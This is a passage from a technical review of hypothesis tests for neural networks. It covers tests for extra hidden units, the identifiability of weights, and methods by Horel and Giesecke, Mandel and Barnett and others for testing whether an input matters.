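The alternative is to search over the hidden unit's input weights and use thresholds that account for the search. Cho, Ishida and White (2011), in *Revisiting Tests for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks*, study a linear regression with one added hidden unit. With a single input, the model is

y = α + βx + λΨ(δx) + ε,

where Ψ is a smooth activation. The relationship is linear if the unit is dead (λ = 0), which leaves δ unidentified, but also if it is constant (δ = 0), which leaves only the sum α + λΨ(0) identified. Cho and colleagues call this the twofold identification problem, and note that earlier neural network tests considered only one of the two cases at a time.

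If λ = 0, the statistic is a maximum over δ, as in the tanh example. For each δ, we remove from Ψ(δx) the part that a constant and x can explain, and measure how well the remainder fits the residuals. As δ approaches zero, so does the remainder, and the formula for the statistic becomes 0/0. The standard theory avoids this by excluding a neighbourhood of δ = 0.

If δ = 0, we can expand the unit in powers of δ:

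λΨ(δx) ≈ λΨ(0) + λΨ′(0)δx + ½λΨ″(0)δ²x².

The intercept absorbs the first term and the linear regression absorbs the second, leaving only the x² term, whose coefficient depends on δ². The usual quadratic approximation therefore fails, so Cho and colleagues expand the log-likelihood to fourth order. For a given λ, the coefficient of x² can take only one sign, so the best estimate is δ = 0 in about half of all samples. In this case alone, the statistic behaves like max(Z, 0)², which has a 5 per cent threshold of 2.71.

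As δ approaches zero, the rescaled remainder of Ψ(δx) approaches the part of x² that a linear regression cannot explain, so the case δ = 0 adds one limiting direction to the search over δ. Cho and colleagues prove that the maximum over δ, including this limit, gives the correct distribution for the full null hypothesis. Their proof requires stronger conditions than earlier work, including finite eighth moments or similar restrictions, and Ψ″(0) must not be zero.

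For an exponential unit and a normal input with variance 1, the correlation between the scores at δ and δ′ is

J(δ, δ′)/√(J(δ, δ)·J(δ′, δ′)), where J(δ, δ′) = exp(δδ′) − 1 − δδ′.

An inequality due to Davies uses this correlation to give an upper limit on the 5 per cent threshold. The limit is about 5.3 if δ can range from −1 to 1, and about 7.1 if it can range from −3 to 3. Widening the range makes the test more demanding even though the number of weights stays the same.

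For most activations and input distributions, we have to find the threshold by simulation. A common method, which Bruce Hansen published in 1996, has four steps:

1. Calculate the statistic over a grid of input weights and record its maximum.
2. Multiply each residual from the linear regression by a new standard normal number.
3. Recalculate the maximum with these artificial residuals and the same inputs.
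4. Repeat many times, and report the share of artificial maxima that are at least as large as the observed one.

The theorem of Cho and colleagues requires Ψ″(0) to be nonzero, but it is zero for a logistic or tanh unit without a bias. They suggest adding a fixed constant to the unit's input. Without it, the theorem does not apply, and they describe the correct critical values as unknown. The theorem also does not directly cover an ordinary tanh unit, because its adjustable bias can be zero.

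White and Cho solve part of this problem in *Higher-Order Approximations for Testing Neglected Nonlinearity*. If Ψ″(0) is zero but the third derivative is not, the first term that the linear regression cannot fit is proportional to δ³x³. Since δ³ can be positive or negative, the statistic has an ordinary chi-square limit with one degree of freedom when δ = 0 and λ stays away from zero. Their simulations with 50,000 observations matched this distribution closely. The proof requires a sixth-order expansion, and the estimate of δ approaches zero only at the rate n^(−1/6), which is about 0.1 for a million observations. They leave the combined case, in which λ may also be zero, to other work.

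The choice of activation also determines which relationships the test can detect. With a normal input and 50 observations, a test with a cosine unit detected an exponential relationship in over 98 per cent of samples, compared with about half for a sine unit. When the nonlinear part was a logistic curve, only the sine unit's power approached 100 per cent as the sample grew. The cosine unit failed because the cosine is an even function, while the logistic curve is odd apart from a constant. When inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the two are therefore uncorrelated for every input weight.

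### Wider layers and deeper networks

In a deep network, an extra hidden unit has one outgoing weight for each unit in the next layer, so it has ten if that layer has ten units. If the extra unit's input weights and bias were fixed and the rest of the network were regular, the statistic for testing whether all ten outgoing weights are zero would have a chi-square limit with ten degrees of freedom. When the input weights and bias are also trained, the limit is the maximum of many such chi-square variables.

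We can also extend the random-unit approach to this setting by drawing the new unit's input weights in advance and regressing the residuals on the fitted network's Jacobian and the new unit's ten derivatives. The chi-square limit would require the existing network to be at a well-behaved optimum, a condition that fails if the network already contains redundant units.

Rynkiewicz's inequality also applies to deep networks because it holds for any function. But the 2013 limit theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. ReLU networks can behave differently, even if we bound the weights. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and we add the unit max(0, x − t) to a network that does not need it. As t approaches 1, the unit is active for an ever smaller share of inputs, although its input weight stays at 1. After rescaling to mean square 1, its direction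 tends to zero in probability, so it satisfies Fukumizu's condition and the statistic grows without limit. The growth is again slow, because a unit active for 1 per cent of the inputs and one active for 0.01 per cent still have a correlation of about 0.15.

All these limits also assume that training finds the best-fitting weights. If gradient descent misses the best direction, the statistic will be smaller than the theory predicts. Thresholds from a simulation that retrains the network would then depend on the training method as well as the model.

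### How many experts does a mixture need?

A mixture of experts combines several prediction models, called experts, with a gating function that gives each expert a probability that depends on the input. Testing whether the mixture needs another expert raises the same problem, because an expert with zero probability can have any parameters.

*Asymptotic properties of mixture-of-experts models* (Olteanu and Rynkiewicz, 2010) analyses an example with two experts. With probability π(x), the outcome follows a regression with slope b and normal noise of variance 1. Otherwise it is pure noise with the same variance. The pure-noise expert alone is enough if b = 0 or if π(x) is zero everywhere.

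Suppose π is constant and allowed to approach zero. The corresponding direction is exp(bxy − ½b²x²) − 1. For independent standard normal x and y, its mean square is

1/√(1 − 2b²) − 1,

which is 0.41 for b = 0.5, 6.1 for b = 0.7, and infinite at b = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. As b approaches this value, the rescaled direction tends to zero at every fixed x and y. Fukumizu's condition again applies, so the likelihood-ratio statistic diverges. Limiting the slope to moderate values such as 1 does not prevent this, because an expert with a tiny probability can specialise in a few extreme observations. John Hartigan had found the same kind of divergence in 1985 when testing one normal distribution against a mixture of two.

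The statistic does have a finite limit if the average of π(x) must stay above some positive constant and the parameters are bounded. The second expert can then become irrelevant only through its slope, and the limit is the supremum of a squared Gaussian process over the permitted gating functions. But a minimum average probability of 5 per cent excludes models in which the second expert handles only 1 per cent of cases.

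Olteanu and Rynkiewicz expected the extension to general mixtures of experts to be fairly easy, but they did not prove it. Their example has one slope and a fixed alternative expert. In the mixture-of-experts layers of large language models, each expert is a whole network, and the gate usually gives most experts a probability of exactly zero for any one token. These results do not give a null distribution for testing how many experts such a layer needs.

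## Which hypotheses about a network can be tested at all?

Testing whether a network needs another hidden unit is difficult, but the answer at least depends on the true function. The data may contain no information about other hypotheses, such as that a particular weight is zero. Plummer distinguishes the two cases by working out which data distributions a hypothesis about the weights allows.

### Overlapping hypotheses

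In the two-weight model y = abx + ε, suppose the null hypothesis is a > 1 and the alternative is a < 1. The weights (2, 1) satisfy the null and (½, 4) satisfy the alternative, but both give the function 2x and so the same distribution of data. If a test rejects the null 5 per cent of the time at (2, 1), it also rejects it 5 per cent of the time at (½, 4), where the null is false. Its error rates at these two settings are therefore 5 and 95 per cent, and no sample size or choice of statistic can bring their sum below 100 per cent.

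The same argument works for any model. A test is uniformly consistent if its worst false-positive rate over the null and its worst false-negative rate over the alternative both approach zero as the sample grows. If some distribution belongs to both hypotheses, these two rates add up to at least 1, so no uniformly consistent test exists.

### Hypotheses that lie apart

If the two sets of distributions do not overlap, the distance between them matters. The Hellinger distance h between two distributions with densities p and q satisfies

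h² = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)².

The squared Hellinger distance h² is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. For two regression functions f and g with standard normal noise, h² is 1 minus the average of exp(−(f(x) − g(x))²/8) over the inputs. For example, if f(x) = 2x, g(x) = 2.5x and the input is standard normal, then h² ≈ 0.03.

To decide which of two distributions produced a sample, we can choose the one that gives the sample the higher density. The test's two error rates add up to the integral of the smaller of the two sample densities. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, and for n independent observations the integral of that square root is (1 − h²)ⁿ. The error rates therefore add up to at most exp(−nh²). For slopes of 2 and 2.5, 100 observations bring the sum below 0.05.

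Plummer cites classical results of the statistician Lucien Le Cam for testing whole sets of distributions. The usual proof covers each set with small Hellinger balls, tests the balls against each other in pairs, and combines the results. This requires a limited number of balls, which Plummer does not mention. For example, suppose a binary outcome equals 1 with probability ½ at every input under the null, while the alternatives switch between ¼ and ¾ in stripes of any width. Every alternative is equally far from the null, but if we do not know the width, fine enough stripes make any finite sample look like fair coin tosses. A fixed architecture with bounded weights and inputs cannot produce arbitrarily fine stripes, so it meets the condition on the number of balls.

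Some hypotheses don't overlap but have no gap between them, such as ab = 0 and ab ≠ 0. No test of these is uniformly consistent, because a nonzero product can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the same is true of testing whether an ordinary average is zero. A standard test of the slope ab still has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, and its power approaches 1 for any fixed nonzero product as the sample grows.

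The number of observations the test needs to detect a change in the weights depends on where the change starts. Moving from (2, 0) to (2, 0.1) gives a slope of 0.2, which is three standard errors with 225 observations. Moving from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1) gives a slope of only 0.01, so it takes 90,000 observations to reach three standard errors.

Plummer illustrates the theory with reduced-rank regression, a linear regression with several outcomes and a coefficient matrix B of limited rank. This is the same model as a linear network with one hidden layer, and the rank is the smallest number of hidden units that can represent the function. In simulations that kept the smallest nonzero singular value of B away from zero under the alternative, a test of the rank had a false-positive rate near its nominal level, and its power rose with sample size.

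The second hypothesis concerned the sign of one entry in a singular vector of B. Flipping the signs of a matching pair of left and right singular vectors leaves B unchanged, so the data fit both signs equally well. The test's two error rates added up to about 1 at every sample size.

### Three claims about a network

The hypothesis "weight 17 is zero" needs no test if it refers to a trained network, because we can read the weight's value directly. If it refers to the true weights behind the data, it cannot be tested, because different weights can give the same function. Suppose weight 17 connects input x₃ to the first hidden unit, and only the second unit uses x₃, so weight 17 is zero. Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged but makes weight 17 nonzero.

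We can often make a claim about a particular hidden unit testable by rewording it. Reordering the units or flipping their signs doesn't change whether "at least one hidden unit ignores x₃" is true, so for a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer, the network's function determines whether the claim holds. The chi-square test for zero weights in a network of known size is really a test of this claim, since the best fit under the constraint is the same whichever hidden unit we constrain.

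The hypothesis that input x₃ has no effect on the function can be tested under suitable conditions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, write a network as f(Wx), where each column of W contains one input's first-layer weights and f is everything after them. If f is unknown, W is not identifiable, because we can multiply it by any invertible matrix and undo the change inside f. But this multiplication keeps zero columns zero and nonzero columns nonzero, so the set of inputs that the function needs is identifiable.

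The inputs must also vary enough. If x₂ always equals x₁, the functions x₁ and x₂ produce the same data, and we cannot test whether x₂ has an effect. If their correlation is 0.99, a test is possible, but detecting a linear effect of x₂ takes about 50 times as many observations as with uncorrelated inputs. Whether an input has an effect can also depend on its range. For example, max(0, x) is constant if x is always negative.

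We can test whether two trained networks compute the same function on a stated distribution of inputs by running both on random inputs from that distribution and comparing their outputs, which are free of noise. If the networks differ on at least 0.1 per cent of inputs, 3,000 random inputs will reveal a difference with 95 per cent probability. The result does not carry over to inputs outside that distribution, as the two networks for the XOR task show.

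### Critical values from a limit theorem

Most tests of a network's function ask whether an input matters. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, use the null hypothesis that

λ_j = E[(∂f₀(x)/∂x_j)²] = 0,

where f₀ is the true regression function. Their statistic is the same average over the observations, with the fitted network in place of f₀. This is a function-level quantity, so equivalent weights give the same value.

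To find its distribution, write the fitted function as f₀ + h/r_n, where h is the rescaled estimation error. Under the null, f₀ does not change with x_j, so the statistic is the average of (∂h/∂x_j)² divided by r_n². Horel and Giesecke prove that h converges to a random function h*, and that r_n² times the statistic therefore converges to the average of (∂h*/∂x_j)². With d inputs,

r_n = (n/log n)^((d+1)/(4d+2)).

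For eight inputs and 100,000 observations, r_n² is only about 122. The corresponding factor in a regular model would be n itself.

The function h* maximises a Gaussian process over all functions whose values and derivatives satisfy a bound B, and the critical values are proportional to B². Since B is unknown, Horel and Giesecke add pure-noise inputs to the network and estimate B from the largest test statistic among those inputs. They calculate the limit distribution in two ways. The first uses a series of chi-square variables. The second draws 500 random networks, simulates a normal value for each, and takes the network with the highest value as h*.

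The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded weights, and the number of units must grow with the sample size. The proof requires a limit on how many functions are needed to approximate every function in the class to a given accuracy, and the bounds available for deeper networks are too weak for this proof. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit.

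The simulations used 100,000 observations, little noise, and the function

8 + x₁² + x₂x₃ + cos(x₄) + exp(x₅x₆) + 0.1x₇,

with an irrelevant eighth input. At the 5 per cent level, the test detected all seven relevant inputs in all 250 data sets. The false-positive rate for x₈ was 35 per cent with the series and 0 with the random networks. A test with the correct level would reject about 12 times in 250, so neither version was well calibrated. The random-network version treats the 500 simulated values as independent although the theory makes them correlated, which may be part of the reason. The perfect power is also less impressive than it looks, because even the weakest relevant input, x₇, had a statistic about 2,400 times as large as that of x₈.

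Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid the limit theorem in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*. They calculate derivatives for draws from an approximate posterior, then measure how plausible a derivative of zero is compared with other values. In a noisier version of the same example, their method separated x₈ from the other inputs, while a likelihood-ratio test and a linear t-test did not. However, their mean-field approximation can distort a network's posterior, and a Bayesian evidence value does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

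### Critical values from retraining

Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, also average the squared derivative with respect to x_j, but obtain critical values by retraining:

1. Train a network and calculate the statistic.
2. Shuffle the values of x_j among the observations, leaving everything else in place.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and recalculate the statistic.
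4. Repeat 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled statistics that exceed the original one.

If x_j is independent of the outcome and all other inputs, shuffling it does not change the distribution of the data. The original statistic is then equally likely to have any rank among the 501, provided every network goes through the same training procedure. This holds for any architecture and sample size, even if training does not find the best fit.

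A second test has the null hypothesis that x_j has a linear effect, which means the derivative with respect to x_j is constant. The researchers subtract the average derivative, fit a smooth curve to what remains, and use the curve's mean squared coefficient as the test statistic. To create data that satisfy the null, they fit an additive model with a linear term for x_j, shuffle its residuals, and add them to the fitted values.

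With 500 observations and independent inputs, the first test's false-positive rate was between 2.4 and 5.6 per cent for networks with one or two hidden layers. It detected linear effects about as often as ordinary regression did, and non-smooth effects much more often. The linearity test had a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and detected quadratic and cubic effects in every simulation, a sine wave in 86 per cent and an absolute value in 94 per cent. The main drawback is computing time, since 20 inputs would require 10,000 retrained networks.

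### Comparing predictions on held-out data

In *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) ask how much worse the best prediction becomes without x_j. Their null hypothesis is that removing x_j does not lower the expected log-likelihood.

One test of whether input x_j matters trains a network once, then replaces x_j with its average. Instead of retraining, it uses a shortcut called lazy training, which approximates the network as a linear function of small weight changes and finds the best change by penalised logistic regression. The statistic is the resulting drop in log-likelihood on held-out data, divided by its standard error, and the critical values come from the normal distribution.

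In simulations with 5,000 observations and ten independent inputs, the false-positive rate was 5.9 per cent when the true signal was linear and 4.7 per cent when it was nonlinear. Power was 100 per cent for every relevant input in the linear case and between 96 and 100 per cent in the nonlinear case. Ordinary logistic regression detected three of the nonlinear effects in only 3 to 4 per cent of samples.

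The theory does not explain these good results. It requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n/log n, which is about 8 for 5,000 observations, but the network had more than 3,000 weights. The paper lists over-parameterised networks as future work.

The theorem also does not justify normal critical values under the null hypothesis that x_j is irrelevant. The variance in the theorem is the variance of the difference between the log-likelihoods of the best functions with and without x_j. Under the null, these functions are the same, so the variance is zero. The theorem then shows only that the estimated drop shrinks faster than 1/√n.

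In practice, the test compares two fitted networks on held-out data. If the full network has fitted noise in x_j, the reduced one will tend to predict better, and the test will reject too rarely. If the linear shortcut makes the reduced network's predictions worse, the test will reject too often. The false-positive rates near 5 per cent may therefore not hold in other training settings.

### Testing learned combinations of inputs

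In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) put a matrix B in front of a deep network g, so that the outcome depends on g(Bx). Each row of B defines a learned combination of the inputs, which they call a representation. Penalties remove the rows and columns not needed for prediction. The null hypothesis for input x_j is that column j of B is zero.

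As with Du and colleagues' matrix W, we can multiply B by an invertible matrix and adjust g to undo the change. Tan and colleagues therefore normalise B by requiring each row to have length 1 and a positive first nonzero entry, and the singular values to be positive and decreasing.

These constraints do not make B unique for a general g. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) satisfy them, and so do (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). We can write any function of x₁ and x₂ using either pair. The hypothesis that a column of B is zero is still well defined, because a zero column stays zero under every choice of rows.

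The test for an input standardises the estimated column and compares its squared length with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of representations. In simulations, power was close to 100 per cent for relevant inputs, and the false-positive rate was near 5 per cent for most irrelevant inputs that had passed the selection step.

Another test, for whether a single representation has an effect, splits the data in half, compares fits with and without the representation across the two halves, and uses normal critical values. With 4,000 observations and ten representations, power was above 90 per cent for eight of them and about 10 per cent for the other two, which had small singular values. Power for those two rose substantially with 10,000 observations. The reported false-positive rate was 3.1 per cent, but the "reduced" model in that simulation kept all the representations,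 so the rate does not cover the case where the test drops a redundant one.

This hypothesis also depends on the choice of rows. Suppose the true function depends only on x₁ + x₂. With rows proportional to (1, 1) and (1, 0), the second representation has no effect. With rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both representations are necessary. The same function therefore satisfies the null hypothesis with the first pair of rows and violates it with the second, so the hypothesis is not testable unless something else determines the rows. If the selection step has already reduced B to the fewest possible rows, every representation is necessary and the null hypothesis cannot be true.

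### Correlated inputs

Shuffling x_j breaks its connection with the other inputs as well as with the outcome. The effects of correlated inputs are harder to separate, so the derivative for an irrelevant input varies more in the original data than in the shuffled data. Mandel and Barnett measured the resulting errors with eight inputs. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the effect the same shuffling would have in a linear regression with eight equally correlated inputs.

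| Average correlation | False positives, network | False positives, linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.13 | 9% | 6% |
| 0.60 | 32% | 19% |

The network may do worse than the regression partly because it was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to spread an effect over correlated inputs. We could avoid the problem by drawing new values of x_j from its distribution given the other inputs, but we would need to know or estimate that distribution.

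Horel and Giesecke also tested correlated inputs and found a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent. However, only the relevant inputs were correlated with one another, so the experiment did not cover the difficult case, in which an irrelevant input is correlated with relevant ones.

Tests that measure how much predictions worsen when an input is removed have the opposite weakness. If x₁ and x₂ are near copies, removing either one barely affects the predictions, so both can appear irrelevant even if the outcome depends strongly on what they share. For images, Singh and colleagues therefore test blocks of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels.

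### Training runs and unreached optima

Two training runs on the same data can produce different functions and therefore different test statistics. A standard error that accounts only for sampling variation is then too small. If random initialization and batch selection add as much independent variation as sampling does, a nominal 5 per cent test rejects a true null hypothesis 17 per cent of the time. Averaging the statistic over ten runs reduces this to about 6 per cent.

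Singh and colleagues report conflicting results on whether the top half of the image matters for a network that distinguishes handwritten eights from nines. One result is an importance of 0.034 with a p-value below 0.001, and the other is an importance of 0.005 with a p-value of about 0.39. The paper does not explain the difference, so we cannot tell whether it comes from separate training runs or an error.

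Mandel and Barnett give training variation as one reason for preferring permutation tests. Another is that many large-sample theorems assume a global optimum, which is hard to reach and may be impossible to verify. If training stops early, the network may not have learned a weak effect, and the test loses power. An irrelevant input can also keep some influence from its random starting weights. Limit theorems for the best fit do not cover this influence, but the permutation test allows for it because the retrained networks have the same kind of influence.

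Even a well-trained network only estimates the true function. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a popular importance measure that averages an input's contribution over all orders of adding the inputs. If we insert a fitted model into the formula, the bias can be at least as large as the standard error unless the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n. Flexible models cannot achieve this in general, so the researchers add correction terms similar to those used for treatment effects.

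### Choosing the hypothesis after seeing the network

Picking the most striking of many inputs inflates false positives, just as searching over a hidden unit's weights does. With 50 irrelevant inputs and independent test statistics, the largest statistic looks significant at the 5 per cent level 92 per cent of the time. A Bonferroni correction fixes this only if we count every hypothesis we would have been willing to test.

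Automatic selection raises the same problem. Tan and colleagues test only the inputs that their penalties keep, and their theory assumes that the probability of keeping exactly the right inputs approaches 1. They applied the method to data from 295 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, after a screening step reduced 48,157 gene measurements to 192. Over ten repetitions, the method kept an average of 139 genes, with a standard deviation of 44. They reported p-values for 64 genes chosen from the overlap between repetitions.

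Such variable selection makes the assumption unlikely to hold at this sample size. The theory also requires the number of representations times the number of selected inputs to be small compared with the number of observations. Here the product was about 19,000, or 65 times the number of people.

A simpler safeguard is to split the data, using one part to train the network and choose a hypothesis, and the other to test it. If the hypothesis is about a hidden unit, such as "unit 12 responds more strongly to images of faces", we must keep the trained network fixed during the test, because retraining it on the second part could give unit 12 a different role. With the weights fixed, the unit's output is a function of the input, so a standard comparison of its average outputs on the new images is valid.
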